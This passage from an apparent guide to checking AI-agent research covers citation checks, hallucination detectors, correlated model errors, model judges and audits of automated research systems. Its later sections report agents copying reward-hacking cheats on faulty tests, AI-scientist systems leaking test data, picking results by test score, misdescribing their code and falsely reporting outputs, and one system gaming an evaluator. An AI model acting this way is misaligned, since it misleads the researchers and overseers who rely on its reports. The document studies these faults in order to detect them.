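According to GPTZero, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on 14 May 2026 that authors who submit unchecked AI-generated content, including hallucinated citations, face a one-year ban. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described this to CERN Courier (2026) as stricter enforcement of existing policy. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a non-existent paper or a leftover comment from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

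After the year, an author can ask for reinstatement. In some cases arXiv first requires submissions that have passed peer review elsewhere, and it typically lifts all restrictions after three of these. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, so a scientist could be barred from posting for a year because a colleague's agent invented a reference.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. İlter's experience supports the demand for strong evidence, because anyone who had relied on version 1's program would have accused authors over 939 citations without catching one fabrication. A false reference may also have an innocent cause. One survey credits a feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A.", apparently because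 a database had picked up part of the illustrator's name, Jońca.

Conferences set their own rules, which can change from year to year, so authors need to read the current instructions before submitting.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

A real paper, cited with the correct details, may still not support the agent's sentence. Suppose the manganese report cites a real paper for the claim that manganese also speeds up growth in a related species. The paper might show that manganese helped cells survive heat, or that the culture became denser without growing faster. The relevant sentence might also come from the paper's introduction and describe someone else's experiment, in which case the checker has to read the original report of that experiment.

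For each citation, the checker copies the agent's sentence and the passage that should support it, then chooses one of five verdicts: the passage supports the sentence, supports a weaker version, contradicts it, doesn't address it, or was unavailable. The last verdict follows İlter's rule, because a paper behind a paywall is not evidence for or against the sentence. Searching the full text for the exact words will catch most invented quotations. Numbers take longer to check, because a correct figure can come with the wrong unit, species or concentration.

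Search tools built for academic work help with the earlier checks more than with this one. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, examined 100 references to test whether tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit invent their sources. They almost never did, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code, not the language model, to check that each cited paper is in the catalogue. But the tools copied small errors from their catalogues. And because a language model still writes the sentences about the papers, they also cited real papers for claims that the papers did not support.

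This second fault is probably the more common one in AI-written reports. Outside scientists who checked the research agent Kosmos (also discussed in "Testing whether a reported effect is real") found that only about four in five of its statements about the literature were accurate. That error rate of about one in five is far above İlter's 0.14%, although İlter counted references in survey papers, not statements in an agent's reports. With a good search tool, then, most of the human effort should go into reading the sources.

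Reading every cited source may take too long, since 60 citations at ten minutes each would take ten hours. The checker should start with the statements that would change the experiment if they were false, such as the bacterium's preferred temperature, and then take a random sample of the rest. Even if 20 citations chosen at random from a long list all hold up, as many as 14% of the list could still be unsupported (at 95% confidence), because 0.86²⁰ is about 5%.

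### Contrary work that the agent left out

An agent could cite three papers in which manganese speeds up growth and leave out five in which it has no effect. Every citation would pass the checks described so far. To find the missing papers, the checker has to search for the opposite result, for example with "manganese toxicity" or "no effect of manganese", and look through later papers that cite the agent's main sources. Those later papers may include failed replications and corrections.

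If the trace shows that the agent opened a contrary paper but didn't cite it, the checker can ask why. If all the agent's searches used words such as "enhances" and "promotes", it may never have found contrary work, and someone should repeat the search with neutral terms.

### Whether the finding is new

A claim of novelty is harder to check because it concerns what nobody has found before. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the work in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. An agent noticed a long series of DNA repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes. The layout resembles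 CRISPR, the bacterial system that became a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, and its function is still unknown.

The agent checked for earlier work by comparing the repeats with known systems and searching the literature before it filed its report, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026).

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) recounts that they had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had not published their findings. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Mestre later telling CNN that it was "essentially the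 same finding".

His team had also shared unpublished work with Claude, and he was concerned that Anthropic had used it to train later models. He does not allege that the company took the work deliberately. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. It acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claims novelty only for the repeats and a partner gene beside it.

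Both accounts of the discovery could be true, because Anthropic's statement is about published work and Mestre's is about work that his team kept private. A literature search can test only Anthropic's statement, because it would return nothing whether the Copenhagen team had found ART without publishing it or had never found it. Dated drafts and analyses might show whether the team had found it, but outside scientists have not been able to compare the two sets of evidence.

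A separate question is whether the team's work influenced Claude. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA. This is evidence of how Claude noticed them during the run, but a transcript does not record what a model learned in training. Answering the question would require Anthropic's training records.

A report on an AI-run experiment should claim only that a search found no published description of the result, and should give the databases searched, the search terms and the end date covered. In biology, the search should cover DNA or protein sequences as well as names, since a paper about "jumbotrons" might never mention ART.

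It also helps to ask several specialists. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, reviewed Anthropic's preprint and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". But Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told *The New York Times*, "Many of us know about these systems."

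## Asking the model again and asking other models

An agent may need a figure that nobody has published, such as the preferred temperature of an obscure bacterium, and may need it in the middle of a run, when no specialist is available. The remaining checks all use language models: asking the same model again, splitting its text into single claims for a program to check, or asking a different model. These checks cost little, and they are better at exposing doubtful statements than at confirming true ones.

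### Repeated sampling

A model's reply depends partly on chance. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Replies vary from one attempt to the next at higher temperatures but hardly change at zero, where the model always picks the most likely word.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned this variation into a test. They reasoned that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but change invented details from one reply to the next. The checker asks the same question several more times at a higher temperature and measures how far the new replies agree with the original answer. *SAC3* (2023) describes the result as a score from 0, when the replies agree with the original, to 1, when they disagree. The test needs no database and no access to the model's internal workings.

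Manakul and colleagues tried five measures of agreement, from counting shared words to asking a language model for its judgement. Counting words is cheap but easy to fool. *SelfCheck-Eval*, another detector of this type, estimates the probability of each word in the answer as

$$\hat p(\text{word}) = \frac{n + 1}{N + V}$$

where *n* is how often the word occurs in all the replies together, *N* is their total number of words and *V* is the number of different words. A temperature that appears in every reply gets a high probability, and one that appears only in the original gets a low one. But "thirty-seven" and "37" count as different words. *SelfCheck-Eval* therefore also gives credit for words that occur in very similar contexts. This creates a risk for experiments, because numbers tend to occur in similar contexts, and "30" should not earn credit for "37".

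Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead of words. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature that lets the answers vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "It grows best at 37 °C" and "The optimum is thirty-seven degrees" belong together. "Between 30 and 40 °C" goes in another group, because it follows from 37 °C but does not imply it.
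3. Calculate the share of answers *p*ᵢ in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, which is low if most answers have the same meaning and high if they are scattered:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose the agent in the manganese experiment answers the temperature question ten times, and its answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230, or about 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The table compares this with other possible results for a bacterium that actually grows best at 30 °C.

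| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 37 °C seven times, 30 °C twice, 28 °C once | 0.80 | 2 |
| 37 °C ten times | 0 | 0 |
| 30 °C ten times | 0 | 10 |
| Ten different temperatures | 2.30 | 1 at most |

Ten wrong answers score the same as ten right ones if they all agree. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary. If the training text often gave 37 °C for this species, the model will repeat that mistake as consistently as it would repeat a correct temperature. A majority vote isn't a safe way to choose between answers that vary, either. If ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, and the group of 7 gives 37 °C, the vote would select that wrong temperature.

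Ten identical answers don't even show that the model is consistent. A model that gives some other answer a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of giving its usual answer ten times in a row (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

Early results were good. On GPT-3 articles that people had marked for errors, SelfCheckGPT could outperform methods that had access to the model's own word probabilities. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises evidence that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than word-level confidence did, and that accuracy rose when models answered selectively.

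It is much less clear how well these methods work on the models of 2026. A model that declines to answer when unsure makes fewer arbitrary errors, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be steady ones that sampling cannot detect. But the small models that Nguyen and colleagues examined still tended to guess at some unanswerable questions, which leaves arbitrary errors for sampling to catch. A researcher can measure the share of each kind with a known-answer test, by asking the model 50 questions from the field with documented answers, ten times each, and examining the ones it gets wrong. If it gets eight wrong and gives the same wrong answer every time to five of them, sampling could have detected only the other three.

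### Checking one claim at a time

If a paragraph contains nine true statements and one false one, a single score for the whole paragraph will hide the error. A claim-by-claim checker splits the text into separate claims, looks for evidence on each, and gives each its own verdict. For example, the sentence "This strain grows best at 37 °C, and manganese speeds up its growth by 12%" contains two claims. Once they are split, the second no longer mentions a temperature, so the checker has to add the conditions back or it will test a broader claim than the agent made.

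Vangala, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMat*, built a checker of this sort for materials science. It first samples several answers, measures their entropy and looks for contradictions. If the answer does badly on these tests, the program searches outside sources for relevant passages, and a trained classifier decides whether they support each claim, contradict it or do neither. The program also links claims that resemble one another and treats isolated ones as suspect.

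With this order of steps, an answer that the model repeats consistently can pass the early tests, so the program never looks it up. A repeated mistake such as 37 °C would miss the only check that could expose it. Anyone who copies the design should look up the claims that matter most, even when the model answers consistently.

Vangala and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.2%, a precision of 71.2% (the share of flags that are right) and a recall of 62.03% (the share of hallucinations that get flagged). These figures are hard to interpret. If each answer was classed as either hallucinated or sound, the figures imply that about 28% of the answers were hallucinated, but 72% of the answers in the dataset are labeled "high hallucination". The figures may instead be averages over the dataset's three classes.

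The labels are also doubtful, because a program assigned them by measuring how closely each answer from Llama 2, an old model, resembled a reference answer. Such a program would rate an answer with "30 °C" in place of "37 °C" as almost identical to the reference, and may mark a correct answer wrong because its wording is unfamiliar.

Even a decent checker produces mostly false alarms if false claims are rare. Suppose it catches 62% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, which is roughly what the published figures imply on the simple reading. In a report with 100 claims, two of them false, it would flag about 11, and only one of those flags would be right. That matches the 10% precision of İlter's first pass over references. The checker still helps, because a person can check 11 claims faster than 100, but there is a fair chance that it will miss one of the false claims.

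Vangala and colleagues also measured how much hallucination scores vary when the same question is worded differently. Their consistency score is the standard deviation of the hallucination scores within each group of rewordings. The three least consistent groups scored 1.095, which is what five wordings would produce if two answers fell in one extreme class and three in the other. It is therefore worth rewording a question as well as repeating it, because rewording can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing.

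New hypotheses are harder to check because no knowledge base contains them. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents KnowHD, a program that scores how well existing knowledge supports the steps of the reasoning behind a hypothesis. For example, an agent might argue that heat produces damaging oxygen compounds in cells, that some bacteria break these down with an enzyme containing manganese, and that manganese should therefore relieve heat stress. A program can look up the first two statements even if nobody has tested the third.

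In tests on biomedical questions, models struggled to generate true hypotheses, but KnowHD's scores helped to pick out the true ones from a larger set. Human evaluations supported this. A well-grounded hypothesis can still be false, and the scores probably favour ideas close to what is already known. The scores are most useful for deciding which hypothesis to test first.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

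Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the questions. If the second model gets wrong half of the questions the first one gets wrong, both will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

If their errors are independent, the two models agree on 82% of the questions, and the agreed answer is wrong about 1.2% of the time. With the correlated errors, they agree on 90%, and the agreed answer is wrong about 5.6% of the time. When the models agree, the second opinion therefore reduces the risk of error by a factor of eight if the errors are independent, but by a factor of less than two if they are correlated.

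In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on two large sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Errors coincided more often between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also coincided more often between more accurate models, even when the companies and architectures were different. A strong checker may therefore make errors more like the agent's than a weak one would.

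These percentages measure how often two wrong answers match. The "half the time" in the example is how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Both affect how often an agreed answer is wrong. On four-choice questions, if the second model errs half the time when the first does and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, an agreed answer is wrong about 3.4% of the time. If the models erred independently and chose among the wrong answers at random, the figure would be 0.4%.

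Some of the overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can attract two models that have nothing else in common, just as it attracts students. This is still a problem for a checker, because the models agree on a wrong answer. But if the answer key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly seem to share an error, and this would affect the most accurate models most. Kim and colleagues may therefore overstate how often good models share real mistakes. Their models also date from 2025 or earlier.

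A newer experiment deliberately gave the checker the same flaw as the model it was checking. Mint Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes work by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to interpret another model's internal signals. They trained oracles from versions of the model OLMo-2 that had a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it shared with the model it was checking, but could detect the other one. Another 20 models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern.

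Models also share blind spots in real research. In the physics calculation described in "What a specialist checks, and what specialists miss", three models missed the same terms.

A second model can still catch many errors. In Zhou's astrophysics pipeline, it found the coding errors that the automatic tests had missed, but it also rejected many correct changes. Disagreement between models is a good reason to investigate, but it does little to show which model is right.

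### Models as judges of research

Researchers also use models to judge whether an answer is right, a method is sound or an idea is promising. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which one model's answers serve as the answer key for marking another's. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it gave the same answer itself, and marks a correct answer as wrong if its own was wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Kim and colleagues advise measuring each judge's errors on questions with known answers before relying on its marks.

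Research proposals have no answer key, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident. The model being tested has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

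The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both do very well on general tests of agents. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, that two other newer models scored near chance.

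Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

The human judgements used as the standard are not very reliable either. The researchers' agreement was an estimated 53% before discussion, and reached 77% only after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had filtered out the less confident and closer judgements. Nobody ran the experiments to find out whose preferences were right. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

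*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a much better result on a related skill, designing experiments. The model designs a series of machine-learning experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model sees each result before designing the next. Across eight tasks, the best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

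Feedback may explain much of the difference. In *TasteVal* a bad idea soon leads to a bad result, and the model can abandon it. In *TASTE* the model has only the text of the proposals. The comparison is loose because the tests also differ in tasks and models. Still, it suggests that an agent's opinion of a design is a poor substitute for a small trial.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the literature available in 2025. It compared them with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. A proposal that nobody published may be better than one that somebody did, but judging an experimental plan mostly means judging concrete approaches.

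Agents may also learn to optimize for the judge's rating. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's assessment, not a measurement, but it is a reason to keep some of the checking criteria out of the agent's instructions. Judging is easier when the judge is given both things to compare, such as a method section and the code, as in "Comparing the report with the code, the data and the logs".

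### What happens when agents see each other's work

A checker that can see the first agent's work may copy its faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around this test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed it, or report the fault. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled as accepted or rejected.

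| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat after review by another model | 34% |
| New problem, same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39% |
| New problem, after an empty record | 32% |

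The reviewing model approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats then cheated too. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the record supplies a method, since a teammate's cheat is the only passing code an agent can see. Permission can have an effect even when there is nothing to copy. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told in the instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out.

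Corrections worked best when they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one honest teammate warned that the test was faulty, and 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. If the same happens with scientific claims, removing a false figure from an agent's shared notes would be safer than leaving it there with a correction beside it.

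That extension is uncertain, because Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differ greatly. Many of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

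An agent that does not copy a fault may still leave it in place. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. A checker needs explicit instructions to look for faults in existing work, and planting a fault is a good way to test whether it looks for them.

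### Setting up the second opinion

Models from different families still often make the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' HuggingFace data, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time if they came from different companies and had different architectures, and about 54% of the time if they shared both. Even the 40% figure is about three times what random choice would produce, but using a model from a different family is still worthwhile because it usually costs nothing. Two products with different names may use the same model, so it is also worth checking which model each one runs on.

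The second model should start in a new conversation, without the first model's history. In Vaid's experiments, this reduced cheating on the next problem from 70% to 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen cheating. The fresh agents still received the first agent's written notes, so a short handover need not make the check less reliable, as long as someone has read it for unsupported claims.

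A question that checks a model's answer should leave that answer out, because models tend to agree with their users. For example, "At what temperature does this species grow best?" is a better check than "Is it right that this species grows best at 37 °C?", which makes a yes more likely. A person or a program can then compare the new answer with the first. A second model checking an analysis should get the raw readings and the plan, but not the fitted result. A model checking its own draft should likewise answer each factual question without seeing the draft.

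Asking for a derivation gives the checker more to test than asking whether the result looks right. Suppose the agent reports growth rates of 0.50 per hour without manganese and 0.56 with it, which is the 12% difference. A second model can calculate that if both groups start with the same number of cells and grow exponentially for five hours, the wells with manganese should contain e^(0.06 × 5), or about 1.35, times as many cells as the wells without it. Anyone can compare that ratio with the sensor's readings at five hours, after subtracting the cloudiness of wells with no bacteria. If the measured ratio is 1.1, there is a problem with the curve fitting, the data or the assumption of exponential growth, even if both models had called the result correct.

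## Comparing the report with the code, the data and the logs

The manganese report also describes the agent's own work, such as dropping two wells. Another model can't confirm this account from general knowledge, but a checker can compare it with the code, the raw readings, the output files and the trace.

### Five comparisons

Re-running the code is a good first step because it is mostly automatic. The checker copies the submitted program and the raw readings to a fresh computer or software container with nothing left over from the agent's session, installs the listed software versions and runs the program. If the program works only in the agent's workspace, it depends on a file or setting that the agent didn't hand over. A program that uses random numbers needs several runs to show how much its result normally varies. If five runs give differences between 11.8% and 12.3%, a reported difference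 of 12% is consistent with those runs, but 14% is not. When a full re-run would take a week, the checker can repeat just the final analysis from saved intermediate files.

Every number in the report should also appear in an output file produced by the final version of the program. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. Comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the files' contents, shows whether two files are identical.

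The checker then compares the method section with the code. Each step in the method section needs code that carries it out and that the program actually reaches, so searching for a component's name, as ABE-Ralph does, isn't enough. Each important step in the code also needs a description in the report. Filters that discard data and fallbacks that fill in a value when a calculation fails are easy to leave out. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that set out to improve Graph WaveNet, a traffic-forecasting model, by adding a correction to its predictions. The first version replaced the model instead, so its score, though real, came from a different method from the one planned.

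The trace shows how many times the agent ran the analysis. If it tried six ways of fitting the growth curves and reported only the one that gave 12%, the report should also include the other five results. The contract lists the expected runs, so a reader can check this by counting the runs against that list.

The trace may also show that the agent used test data to choose its result. In machine learning, researchers fit a method on training data, compare versions on validation data, and use the test data once, for the final score. Choosing the version with the best test score inflates the reported score. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and their scores on a test of 1,000 items vary independently. Each score will typically be off by about 1.4 points, and the best of the five will average about 71.7%, so a paper that reports only the best score would overstate the method's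 accuracy by about 1.7 points on average.

A missing record doesn't prove that a claim is false. Wang and colleagues audited claims made by their own research system, XCIENTIST, and by three others. Their automatic audit, which had a fixed budget, could not settle 172 of its 344 checks on the other three systems. GPT-6 Astra then searched further and found support in 113 of these cases and a contradiction in 34, leaving 25 unresolved. People also reviewed 20 of the audit's verdicts and changed six to "supported", five of them after finding run records that the audit had lacked. A checker should therefore ask for the missing file before concluding that an agent made something up. Only 26 of 362 checks on XCIENTIST, which keeps records of its runs as it works, were unverifiable at first, although its own builders ran the audit.

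### What the finished paper leaves out

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper without human help. The researchers invented a task so that neither system could succeed by remembering published work. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples. The researchers used this task to look for four faults.

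One possible problem was choosing easy tests. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, listed in random order under meaningless names. The only clue to difficulty was the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in only 350 of 1,000 research plans, but 47% of the datasets it named came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the instructions left out the previous scores, that share was 18%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread.

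To detect peeking at the test answers, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a higher score would be suspicious. In 20 runs of each system, The AI Scientist v2 exceeded this limit five times, with three perfect scores, and Agent Laboratory exceeded it once. Luo and colleagues found no peeking. In the runs that exceeded the limit, the systems had tested on part of the data or on new data they had generated. Agent Laboratory also generated its own data in a run that stayed below the limit. Neither of its papers from these two runs disclosed the change, so both are methodological hallucinations.

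The third fault Luo and colleagues looked for was choosing measures that make the results look better. The task had two equally reasonable scores, one giving more weight to items with many different shapes and the other to items with many different colours. They altered the test labels to lower one score or the other, then checked which scores the systems reported. They found no sign of deliberate misuse, but the choices had little to do with the research question. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory used only that score in all 20 runs. When they listed the colour score first, it used both scores in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

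The last fault was choosing results by their test scores. Both systems compare several candidate projects and continue with the one they rate highest. Luo and colleagues gave the systems sets of five candidates whose training, validation and test results all gave the same ranking. They then reversed the test ranking, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score.

| Candidate chosen, in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original results | The AI Scientist v2, test results reversed |
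|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test results would have made the same choices both times. This was the clearest of the four faults, and readers of the finished paper can't see it, because the paper contains only the winning candidate.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the trace and code help a checker. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and added faults by hand where the systems had produced too few. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the trace and code as well.

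| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, trace and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaking test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half of the projects were faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Over 800 judgements, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 1.8 points, so 51.4% is no better than guessing. With only the paper, the model flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, so its flags were almost worthless. It did much better with the trace and code, flagging 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones, but it was still far from reliable. If one paper in ten had a fault, the model would flag about 35 of every 100 papers, and only about eight of those flags would be right.

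The model received the trace and the code together, so the results can't show which helped more. Faults added by hand may also be easier to find than natural ones. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both traces and code for AI-generated papers, though few research systems release full traces.

Both systems date from 2025, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini because its default coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer available. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what agents do in late 2026. Two of the findings should last longer because they don't depend on the model. Any system can commit the fourth fault if it shows test scores to the part that chooses the result, and no model can detect a discarded run by reading a paper that doesn't mention it.

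### An audit of 75 papers

A more recent audit looked at complete papers and the programs behind them. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, had five research systems each write three papers on five computing problems, such as reducing the cost of sending data between cloud data centres. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit applies a standard that Meng and colleagues call Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must lead back through recorded steps to a source. It makes four checks:

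- Score verification re-runs the submitted program and compares its score with the one in the paper. The tolerance is 1%, or more if the program's results vary from run to run.
- The specification check looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting a gap in the evaluator, the program that calculates the score. Five model judgements decide by majority vote.
- Reference verification looks up every bibliography entry in scholarly catalogues.
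- Method-code alignment uses repeated model judgements to decide whether the method section describes the algorithm in the code.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with rule violations | Phantom references | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (1.5%) | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (21%) | 5 of 15 |
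| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9%) | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score column covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the computer's speed. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory, which explains their high rates of phantom references. AutoResearchClaw's three phantom references were the same entry in three papers. That entry listed a real publication under the wrong title and came from a hand-written list supplied with the software.

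Scores failed to reproduce for several reasons. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that the system had not submitted. In four papers by The AI Scientist v2, the headline score came from a different experiment than the one the submitted program runs. One of these programs scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, from a side experiment that tested the effect of removing one component. In nine other cases, the paper's figure was within 5% of the re-run. Random variation could explain any one of these gaps, but all nine made the result look better, which would rarely happen by chance.

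An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, a failure that a reader could detect without a re-run. The paper was internally consistent because the system had substituted its own measure and used it for every comparison.

A paper's score can be nearly correct even when its description of the method is false, as another AutoResearchClaw paper shows. It reported a score of 3,311 on a problem about scheduling database transactions. The re-runs averaged 3,214, about 3% lower and just outside the tolerance. The paper attributed its score to a system called STAR, which supposedly detected conflicts with a compact binary code, estimated the cost of each schedule with a shortcut, and spaced out the most contested transactions. The submitted program did none of this and ran the full simulator every time. A researcher who built on STAR would be starting from a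 method that nobody had tested.

Meng and colleagues designed the best-performing system, ScientistOne, to meet the same standard that the audit applies. They had to adapt the other four systems to the tasks, and The AI Scientist v2 was such a poor fit that they advise against comparing it with the others on rule violations or method descriptions. People confirmed the problems that the first three checks found, but nobody searched systematically for problems that the checks had missed.

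At least one of those was in ScientistOne's own work. One problem was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. In one run, ScientistOne's program changed the order of the columns from one block of rows to the next, then put the original headings back, leaving values under the wrong headings. The evaluator accepted the result because it counted rows and characters but did not check whether values were still in the right columns. Only one of the five judgements flagged this, so the audit counted the paper as clean. DeepScientist found the same gap, and its paper also passed, with two judgements flagging it. A majority flagged AI-Researcher's. When Meng and colleagues raised ScientistOne's search budget fivefold, the share of candidate solutions that gamed the score on this problem rose from about 0% to about 70%.

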